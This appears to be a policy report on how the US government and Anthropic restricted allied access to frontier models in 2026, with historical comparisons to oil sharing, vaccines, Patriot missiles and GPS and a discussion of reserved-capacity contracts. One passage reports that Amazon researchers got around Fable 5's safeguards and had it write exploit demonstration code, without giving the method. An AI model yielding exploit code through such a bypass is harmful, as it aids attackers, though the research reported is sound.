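In April, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an unnamed official confirmed this to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web, officials opposed it because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government. The NSA was already using the model.

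The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that Trump's adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the capacity would take time to arrive. The reports therefore give compute as a reason for the objection, but they rely on unnamed sources.

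Anthropic disagreed, saying through a spokesperson that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In April, Anthropic had told Fortune that compute was a constraint across the whole industry. Both statements could be true, since a company can be short of chips for millions of subscribers and still have enough for 70 more organisations. Anthropic also had an interest in playing down the problem, because it wanted the expansion.

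If Anthropic had set aside a fixed number of chips for Mythos and every organisation had used the model equally, going from 50 organisations to 120 would have cut each one's share by 58%, including the NSA's. But Anthropic could have reserved the NSA's share and divided the rest among the others, or moved some chips over from its commercial service. The government's concern was therefore a good reason to ask for reserved capacity, but it only weakly justified keeping 70 organisations out.

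Officials wanted to put the US government ahead of all new users, and any American companies among the 70 had to wait too. The objection therefore also differed from the usual idea of domestic priority. Allies still lost more from the delay because most existing users were American.

The delay lasted about five weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join, twice as many as the company had proposed in April. Anthropic had worked on the expansion for several weeks with the US government and others. In May it had also signed its SpaceX deal for more chips. So the compute shortage may have been real in April and over by June, or the security concerns may have been the main obstacle all along.

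### An offer to more than 15 countries

The 150 organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It chose these organisations by what they protect, with no obvious preference for Americans.

According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times listed 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India and Switzerland had been in the top tier of the 2025 export rule. None of the six NATO members that border Russia was on the list, although at least two of the countries went unnamed. Britain was also missing, but it already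 had access through its institute.

Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so some were probably still waiting when the June order arrived. By the time of the announcement, the first partners had been using Mythos for eight weeks and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Allied users benefited indirectly if those flaws were in software they shared with American companies. But a German power company would still have had to wait to check software that only it used.

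### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products based on the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Fable 5 to help test its safeguards, and ordinary allied customers had equal access to it at launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received the order to keep both models from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models continued to work.

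The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Attackers could already get Kimi, a Chinese model, for free, so if Anthropic's tests were right, the order did little to stop them from finding these vulnerabilities.

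Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government blamed the company's behaviour as well as the flaw. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust. The company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. It is hard to tell how much of the order was about security and how much was about the company's strained relationship with the government, but none of the explanations involved a lack of chips.

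The ban may not have been aimed at allies. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that officials wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger. This is consistent with export law, which gave officials no direct power over sales to Americans at home.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost access to it. The disruption was limited because the model had been on sale for only three days and older Claude models still worked. The same order would have done far more harm after a year, once hospitals had trained their staff on the model and retired their old systems.

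### Why the legal step was new

Mayer Brown considers the June order novel because it treated the model itself, not only its weights, as controlled technology, and treated ordinary use over the internet as an export. That went against the Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

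The letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a part of the 2018 export control act that allows temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Anthropic needed a licence to let a hospital in Leeds use Fable 5, even though Britain is one of the US's closest intelligence partners.

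The department could instead have published the technical abilities that worried it, using a temporary category in its list of controlled products, and it could still do this for future models. Allies would benefit from a published rule because they could argue in advance for an exception like the one the 18 favoured countries received in 2025.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Washington to exempt British nationals and companies from the restrictions. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reproduced in Awesome Capital, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone.

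The official had a point, because if Fable's safeguards were unsafe, a criminal with a British account could have exploited them as easily as anyone else. But so could a criminal with an American account, which makes nationality a poor basis for the original order. An exemption would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could not reliably tell a British user from a French or Chinese one.

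Allied leaders raised the matter at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Diplomats said several countries discussed wider access with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). RUSI found that the leaders' meeting with the companies did not address the order and was inconclusive.

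Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, saw it as evidence that the country needed more AI capability of its own. A group of British defence companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, though the government already had a £500 million fund for British AI companies.

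More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from American companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order, which they argued was making it harder for defenders to find and fix flaws.

### American organisations get Mythos first

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter allowing it to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations. These included major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Many belonged to the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's 2026 article *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*.

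The letter also exempted the organisations' foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American bank, for example, could use Mythos 5 again. The government now chose users by employer instead of citizenship. All the employers it chose were American, so an American engineer at a French bank in Paris could not use the model.

At almost the same time, two White House offices asked OpenAI, on security grounds, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confined the first release to the United States but said it expected broader availability within weeks.

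The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. DW cites a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security problems, among other conditions. By then the company had trained a new filter that, in Anthropic's tests, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter would also make Fable 5 refuse harmless programming requests more often, for both American and foreign users.

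Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The allocation in effect reserves capacity for the home government. It is probably small compared with the capacity used for Anthropic's commercial service, but the company announced nothing similar for allied governments.

Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

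A chip shortage cannot easily explain why the foreign partners were still waiting. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they should need similar amounts of compute for the same work. Anthropic was about to offer Fable 5 to customers it numbered in the hundreds of millions. If 200 million of them used it, each of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners would have to use as much compute as a million ordinary customers to match them.

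Fable's return did show signs of scarcity. Through 7 July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits. But the limits depended on the customer's plan, so a subscriber in Madrid had the same limits as one in Chicago on the same plan.

### Europe and Asia after the shutdown

On 1 July, the European Commission said it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. By then, EU institutions had gone 12 weeks without Mythos, although Anthropic had offered it to organisations in several EU countries. Meanwhile, the institutions had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI provides to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

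This was a useful substitute. In British government tests, the standard GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Having two suppliers therefore protected the EU from the worst effects of losing access to one. But both suppliers were American, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had just gone first to an approved group in the US.

AI developers were an obstacle too, along with the US government. RUSI notes that they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may fear that anything the office learns while testing a model will lead to demands or fines. Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, which may partly explain why it got Mythos in April and EU institutions did not.

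Politics complicated the talks further. The EU had sent a delegation to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models. A Commission spokesman said that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", while Trump complained that Europe was losing its way in business. During this period the EU joined the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative but did not gain access to Mythos in return.

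In mid-July, the White House took more control over who could use restricted models. Constantin, citing a CNBC report, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI now had to get government approval for the partner lists of their cyber defence schemes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

This added a second decision-maker for allies. In June, a Japanese electricity company that wanted Mythos had to satisfy Anthropic's security requirements. From July it also needed the approval of American officials, who did not publish their criteria. Japan and South Korea started from a good position because Anthropic had included organisations from both countries in its expansion. The Philippines and Thailand also have defence treaties with the US, but neither was among the 14 named countries.

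Stanciuc reported that access to the models was also a concern at the NATO summit that summer. Membership of the alliance had not been enough to secure access, since Poland was not among the 14 named countries. Only 8 of those countries belonged to NATO, and two of the others, India and Switzerland, have no defence treaty with the US.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain's early access proved less secure than it had seemed in the spring. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A month later, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

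By then the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), summarising the Telegraph's report of 11 October, says that developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The request may explain Anthropic's decision in September, but the company could have had its own reasons.

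A compute shortage is very unlikely to explain the request, because evaluators need so little compute. British testing can also help the US. In July, for example, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly assessed the hacking ability of China's Kimi K3. Blocking the institute also did not stop ordinary British users from buying a model once it was released.

Britain lost time in the dispute that it could not make up later. An evaluator who sees a model two weeks before its release can ask the developer to fix a dangerous flaw, but after the release can only warn people who are already using the model.

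By December, testing appeared to have resumed. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" and described its relationship with Anthropic as strong. The minister did not promise that developers would submit every model.

The answer responded to a question from the Conservative MP David Reed about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A pause that applies to everyone delays allies' access but does not put them at a disadvantage. Reed also asked about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. Such a power could be fairer to allies than export controls, because officials could halt work on a dangerous model instead of banning foreigners from using it.

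### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Who waited or lost access | Measure of parity affected | Length | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Most companies in allied countries | Release date | 8 weeks until the announced expansion | Security |
| White House objection, late April | About 70 organisations | Release date | About 5 weeks | Security and compute |
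| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | All users | Protection against withdrawal | 19 days for Fable 5 | Security, with political distrust |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Foreign Glasswing partners | Release date | At least 4 days longer than for approved US organisations | Security |
| First release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Everyone outside an approved US group | Release date | OpenAI expected weeks | Security |
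| EU institutions' request for Mythos | EU institutions | Release date | At least 12 weeks | Security, perhaps also wariness of regulators |
| Government approval of partners, July | Applicants for restricted models | Release date and protection against withdrawal | Open-ended | Security |
| Request not to share models with Britain, reversed by October | Britain's AI Security Institute | Release date, for testing before launch | At least a month, if it explains Anthropic's September decision | Unclear, probably political |

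Compute was a factor in one of the eight episodes, and security mattered at least as much there. In two others, the order of 12 June and the release of GPT-5.6, many or all American users also had to wait. Allies were at a clear disadvantage mainly when Anthropic, in April, or the US government, in June, drew up a list of trusted users.

The June order showed that the US government can cut off its allies within hours, and that even a close ally such as Britain may not get an exemption. The expansion of Glasswing showed that a developer short of chips may still offer its most restricted model to dozens of foreign organisations. The reversals in June and October suggest that allies can regain access within weeks, at least when American companies want the same outcome.

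Eight cases are too few to say how often allies will lose access or which cause will dominate. The cases are also not independent, since five concern only Anthropic's models and all eight took place under one US administration. In nearly all of them, the government or the developer was worried about hacking. A model valuable mainly for designing drugs or running factories might raise fewer security objections but lead to much stronger demands to serve American companies first.

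The record probably also understates the effect of scarce compute. An export order is widely reported, but a developer can turn away a Danish company by delaying a contract or offering a low usage limit, and the company may never learn whether an American competitor got better terms. Price and quantity are missing from the table, which may mean that developers treated allies equally or that nobody outside the companies could compare their treatment.

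The usage limits that Anthropic published applied equally to Americans and foreigners. That is encouraging for allies, but in 2026 the company could ease its shortage by renting more chips at a high price. Nobody has yet seen what it would do if there were no more chips to rent and American customers were complaining that Europeans had taken their capacity.

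## Historical comparison: how allies have shared other scarce goods

Allies have shared other scarce goods with mixed results. In 1974, the United States and its allies agreed on rules for sharing oil. Allies have since had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines and Patriot missiles. They have also relied on American navigation satellites, whose signal the US military used to degrade deliberately.

### Oil: reserves did the work of the sharing formula

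In October 1973, Arab producers placed an oil embargo on the United States and the Netherlands. The Netherlands belonged to the European common market, but its neighbours had no agreed way of helping it. Schramm (2023), in *The Neglected Integration Crisis*, recounts that the European Commission proposed an oil-sharing mechanism, but member states could not agree on a common position. Restrictions on oil exports also undermined the free movement of goods between them.

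A year later, 16 countries, including the US, Japan, West Germany and Britain, founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* reproduces the founding treaty with later amendments. Each member must hold emergency reserves, at first 60 days' worth of net oil imports and now 90. If the group loses oil equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member must cut its consumption by 7%. If the loss reaches 12%, the compulsory cut is 10%. Members then divide the remaining oil by a formula:

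$$S_i = P_i - \frac{R_i}{R}\,(P - Q)$$

S_i is the oil that country i is entitled to, P_i is its consumption after the compulsory cut, and R_i is the reserve it must hold. P and R are the totals for all members, and Q is the oil available to the group. A member with more than its entitlement gives up the excess, and a member with less receives the difference.

Suppose the group has two members that each use 100 barrels a day. Country A produces 50 and imports 50, while country B imports all 100. An embargo cuts B's imports by 20 barrels. The group has lost 10% of its supply, so each member must cut its use to 93 barrels. Together they still need 186 barrels but have only 180. The other 6 come from reserves, 2 from A's and 4 from B's, because B imports twice as much. With 2 barrels coming from its reserves, A is entitled to keep 91 of its other 100, so it sends 9 to B. Both countries end up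 using 93 barrels, although the embargo hit only B.

The founders also made this system hard to block. Once the agency's staff report a large enough loss of oil supply, the measures take effect unless a special majority of governments votes against them within days. In 1973 a joint response would have required a unanimous decision, according to an official IEA history.

By the mid-1990s, when the agency published that history, members had never activated the system. Only Sweden had formally asked them to, in May 1979, after the Iranian revolution. The treaty has a separate rule for a shortage in a single country, which must absorb the first 7% itself before the others make up the rest. Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7%, but its request did not get enough support. The agency's staff attributed the shortfall to a harsh winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, technical problems and Swedish price controls,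 and found several oil companies willing to consider helping.

The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Crisis of Oil Information* gives a less friendly account, based on internal memoranda. The companies declined to supply enough oil until Sweden substantially relaxed its price controls, and an Exxon official said they would otherwise have had to sell at a loss. Both accounts treat price controls as part of the problem. The treaty bound governments but not oil companies, so Sweden got its oil partly by making it worth selling. An AI developer would have the same reason to withhold supply if an allied government tried to cap the price of tokens.

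The largest test came in 2026, when war in the Middle East nearly stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait, and the supply loss was larger than in 1973, according to IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026). On 11 March the agency's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, equal to about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. Each member contributes in proportion to its oil consumption, according to IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. The oil goes onto the world market, where any country can bid for it, so a release does not guarantee any member a share.

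Members kept the promise, but slowly. They had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October and planned to release roughly another 100 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The IEA notes that other supplies also helped, including a surge in American crude exports. But in April the agency's head, Fatih Birol, complained that several countries were hoarding stocks and restricting exports, according to Reuters' *IMF, World Bank, IEA urge countries to stop hoarding energy supplies* (2026). Birol did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether any were IEA members.

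### Why the oil rules do not transfer easily

The oil trigger compares current supply with past consumption, so it would probably not have been met in the AI shortage of spring 2026, when the supply of computing power was growing but demand was growing faster. The IEA's director also decided in 1980 that the system should not be used for ordinary market fluctuations or shortages that were about to end.

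The June order against Anthropic was closer to what the founders had in mind, because a government deliberately cut off supply. But the oil procedure can take 23 days, 8 to confirm and 15 to implement, which is longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was off sale.

The other obstacle is that nobody can store inference, as the comparison between AI and the US oil reserve showed. The members' combined oil stocks rose from 109 days of net imports in 1975 to 168 in 1994, which is a large part of why they never needed the formula. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing work that can wait. Where the hardware suits both jobs, a developer could pause a training run and give the chips to customers within minutes, whereas a diverted tanker takes weeks to arrive. The developer could also take the chips back just as fast.

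The United States also had a selfish reason to sign the oil treaty. The US government's audit office, GAO, found in 1981 that the country would have to divert imports to other members in most disruptions, but would benefit if it were the target of another embargo. Every founding member could imagine needing oil from the others, but with AI the US is always the country being asked to share.

The treaty also changed American law. According to OpenJurist's *Part B*, a US statute lets the government send American petroleum products to other members despite certain export restrictions, but only after the members have activated the sharing formula. Allied users of AI models have no comparable exception. Because oil companies could have breached competition law by planning deliveries together, Congress gave them a defence against antitrust suits in 1975. A joint allocation body for AI would probably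 need something similar.

### Vaccines: the contracts that mattered were the government's own

Rich countries ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Canada signed contracts for several doses per resident, many of them with American companies. In December 2020 President Trump signed an order giving Americans priority for vaccines that the US government had bought. The government had bought most of the early American output in advance and used the Defense Production Act to put its suppliers' orders first, though it never formally banned exports.

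Canada got its early Pfizer doses from Belgium, although Pfizer had a factory in neighbouring Michigan. The first significant American shipments came in March 2021, when the US agreed to lend 1.5 million AstraZeneca doses to Canada and 2.5 million to Mexico. American regulators had not authorised that vaccine, so the loan took no usable doses from Americans. Pfizer began supplying Canada from Michigan in May, once most American adults who wanted a first dose had been able to get one.

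The European Union took the opposite approach, with a public rule and few refusals. From the end of January 2021, vaccine makers with EU contracts needed authorisation to export. By 24 March the European Commission had reported 380 approvals, covering about 43 million doses for 33 destinations, and one refusal. Italy had blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, which made up 0.6% of the doses in all the requests.

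The refusal rate may understate the effect of the rule, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. Australia said in April that it was still missing 3.1 million of the 3.8 million doses it had ordered from abroad. The Commission replied that it had blocked only the one shipment. Decisions not to apply are hard to detect from outside, as are an AI developer's quiet delays to a foreign customer's contract.

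Under the EU's own contract, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million vaccine doses in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of what the EU had expected. The contract required only "best reasonable efforts" to meet the schedule. The Commission sued, and in June a Belgian court ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by late September, far fewer than the Commission had demanded. By then Europe had other vaccines and the worst of the shortage was over. A lawsuit over a few weeks' access to an AI model would be even less likely to finish in time.

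Vaccines are probably the closest of these cases to AI. Private companies had more customers than they could serve, early delivery was worth far more than late, and the producer state could use priority orders instead of an export ban. Allies with their own vaccine factories did better, but hosting an AI data centre would not give an ally the model.

But most people needed only two doses of vaccine at first, so American demand fell sharply once the people who wanted them had been vaccinated. In June 2021, about six months after giving Americans priority, the US promised 500 million Pfizer doses to poorer countries. Domestic priority for AI might last much longer, because American companies can always find more work for a model.

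### Patriot missiles: the queue can change after an ally has ordered

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Allies usually buy it through the US government, which orders from the manufacturers on their behalf. The standard terms let the US government suspend or cancel a sale before delivery in "unusual and compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it. It can therefore change an ally's place in the queue even after the ally has signed an order.

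On 20 June 2024, the White House announced that Patriot interceptors coming off the production line would go to Ukraine before other foreign buyers, and said this would meet Ukraine's needs for about 16 months. The other buyers would still get their missiles, but later. The White House exempted Taiwan and Israel from the delay. Lockheed Martin was making roughly 500 of the newest interceptors a year, so sending even a few hundred to Ukraine meant a significant delay for other buyers.

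Switzerland ordered five Patriot systems in 2022, for delivery from 2026 to 2028. In July 2025 the Pentagon told it that the systems would arrive late because Ukraine had priority. Weeks later, Germany announced that it would receive new Patriot systems sooner than planned, in return for giving some of its own to Ukraine. Germany had something useful to offer the US at that moment besides payment, which Switzerland, a neutral country, did not.

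Ukraine is not a treaty ally, so this decision was based on need. That is mildly encouraging for allied hospitals and power companies seeking an AI model during a cyberattack, but less so for ordinary firms, which would be in Switzerland's position.

An interceptor's owner can keep it for years after delivery. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about fighter aircraft, which stay largely the same after delivery, whereas the provider and Washington can alter or withdraw a hosted AI model at any time.

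Giving an ally extra computing power for AI in an emergency need not disrupt other customers much. Once Ukraine fires a missile, the next buyer has to wait for the factory to make another. If a developer lends chips to a Polish grid operator for three days, its other customers can use them again on the fourth. The supply of computing power also grows much faster than the supply of missiles. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its output from about 600 interceptors a year to 2,000 over seven years. That is growth of roughly 19% a year, compared with about 150% for the computing power of new AI chips.

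### Satellite navigation: dependence without scarcity

Any number of receivers can use a GPS satellite's signal without reducing what others receive. Allies still had reason to worry, because the US military controlled the signal. Until May 2000, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. American forces and authorised allied forces could use a precise encrypted signal.

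This resembles the practice of giving some AI customers a model with fewer safeguards. But selective availability gave civilians of every nationality the same degraded signal. Allied civilians therefore had parity with Americans on quality, though only the US government could decide to withdraw the service.

In 2000, President Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. This made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate, but the US kept the ability to deny the signal in particular regions. In 2002, European governments approved their own navigation system, Galileo, over American objections that its signals might interfere with military GPS. The two sides settled that dispute in 2004.

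The EU paid heavily for its independence from GPS. A plan for private investors to cover much of the cost collapsed in 2007. The EU then budgeted €3.4 billion for the years to 2013 and about €7 billion for 2014 to 2020. These budgets also covered a smaller system that improves GPS accuracy in Europe. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, nearly 15 years after governments approved it.

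Galileo also shows that a shared allied system can exclude an ally. Britain helped pay for and build it, but could not keep full access to its secure government signal after leaving the EU. The British government set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, but abandoned the plan in 2020.

When Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, failed for almost a week in July 2019, most phones could still find their location using GPS. Having two systems under different governments protected users better than either would have alone. A European firm that switches between Claude and ChatGPT still depends on one government, because American companies run both.

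Europe could take 15 years because what it needed to build hardly changed in that time. A position accurate to a few metres is about as useful today as it was in 2002. An AI model can fall behind within months, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building a leading one grows 2- to 3.5-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, the cost would rise about 1,000-fold in a decade.

### When sharing held

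Any lessons from these four cases can only be suggestive. The cases were chosen because they are well known and resemble AI access in some way, and the formula in the most carefully designed agreement was apparently never used.

| Case | Agreed rule for dividing a shortage | Did the supplier need its allies? | How fast supply could grow | What allies got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil after 1974 | Yes | Yes, the US could be embargoed too | Reserves were ready within days or weeks | Joint releases of reserves |
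| American-made vaccines | No, only purchase contracts | Little | Enough for Americans within about six months | Very little until spring 2021 |
| EU-made vaccines | No, only purchase contracts and export permits | Yes, for some ingredients | Rapidly during 2021 | Most exports approved, but some deliveries late |
| Patriot missiles | No, the US could reorder the queue | To some extent | About 19% a year planned | Later deliveries for some |
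| GPS | None needed | Little | No limit on users | Continuous service, blurred until 2000 |

Rules made before a shortage seem to help if they settle who gives up what, as the oil treaty did. The vaccine contracts gave each buyer a quantity and a date but did not specify how to divide the doses if production fell short, so AstraZeneca and the EU argued over that while people waited. The Patriot terms did allow for trouble, but they left the decision entirely to Washington.

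Mutual dependence gives a supplier a reason to keep its word. Pfizer's Belgian factory used fatty molecules made in Britain, so an EU ban on vaccine exports to Britain could have provoked retaliation that harmed Europe's own supply. Cooperation also proved useful to the United States in the 2026 oil crisis, when the Trump administration relied on the International Energy Agency after threatening to leave it, according to E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis*. American dependence on allied chip-makers creates a similar incentive in AI, but it would take effect too slowly to help in a sudden cut-off.

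The vaccine shortage ended because supply grew quickly, while slow growth in production has prolonged the interceptor shortage. AI looks promising by comparison, since few goods have ever become more plentiful so quickly. But Canada benefited in 2021 because American vaccine supply overtook American demand, and fast growth in chip production does not guarantee that the same will happen with AI.

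## Policy designs: contracts, treaties and reserved capacity

An ally can try to secure access to American models by signing an agreement, without hosting data centres. A contract for reserved capacity would protect it in a shortage but do little against a US government order. A licence exception could keep access legal under new export controls, but it would not supply chips. An ally that wants protection against both shortages and government restrictions therefore needs one agreement with a developer and another with the US government.

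Allies have signed many AI agreements with the US government and American companies since 2025. None of the best-known ones guarantees continued access to a frontier model.

### What current agreements promise

The main US programme for selling AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and training. Approved groups get Export-Import Bank loans, diplomatic support and faster export licensing, according to Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive of the software company Snowflake. Allied companies can take part, so a British cloud provider could join an American bid. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) adds that a new corps within the Peace Corps will help buyers use AI in public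 services.

All this helps American companies make sales, but it does not oblige them to keep serving buyers during a shortage. A buyer who wants that guarantee has to negotiate it with the sellers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, warns that companies may favour lucrative customers over strategically important ones. A bill to write an export programme into law has made no progress since January 2026, according to the unofficial tracker congress.wiki (2026).

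Pax Silica comes closer to a promise of access. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and the declaration sets no quantity, date or penalty. The original December 2025 text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, invoked President Trump and called for networks free from the control of countries of concern. A later version on a Lithuanian government website omits both but keeps the access sentence word for word.

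The sentence did not help anyone in June. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel had signed at the launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), but the order against Anthropic still covered their citizens. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, a day before Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

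In November, the US signed a further declaration in San Francisco with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that they left open how to carry out their commitments. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the initiative as a hub-and-spoke model, with one shared declaration and separate bilateral agreements. That structure does not oblige Japan to help Australia if the US cuts Australia off.

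The bilateral deals are similarly loose. The US signed a memorandum called the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025, and similar ones with Japan and South Korea that October. Leicht thinks much of the British deal "points in exactly the right direction" but says it has stalled. According to Scott and Pan, a US partnership with India focuses on regulation and digital infrastructure, while a framework agreement with Japan is partly about critical materials.

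AI developers have also made agreements with governments. OpenAI's country partnerships are mostly limited, and Leicht notes that they are not designed to supply a whole economy. Other arrangements cover testing or cyber defence. According to Chatham House, for example, Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

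Washington can also interrupt these arrangements. Stan reported in September 2026 that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British officials tested them, "because they're American companies" (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

### Contracts for reserved capacity

Under a reserved-capacity contract, a developer sets aside a fixed amount of inference for an allied government or company, regardless of demand from other customers. Large cloud companies already sell reserved capacity for some models. The buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so a hospital group that used a third of its reserve would pay three times as much per token as it would at full use. It could reduce that cost by letting the developer sell idle capacity to customers who agree to give it up at short notice.

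In a shortage, the contract works only if breaking it costs the developer more than keeping it. Suppose a developer has promised an ally 20 units at $1 each and the market price then rises by 58%, as in the earlier example. The developer would gain 58 cents on every unit it diverted to another customer. If p is the contract price, m the market price and d the penalty per unit, the developer has a financial reason to deliver when

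$$d > m - p$$

Here the penalty has to exceed 58% of the contract price. For moderate failures, cloud companies often credit customers 10% or 25% of the monthly bill, which would be too small. They also tend to cap their total liability and exclude lost profits. An ally would need a much higher penalty, or a court order requiring delivery, which courts rarely grant for commercial services.

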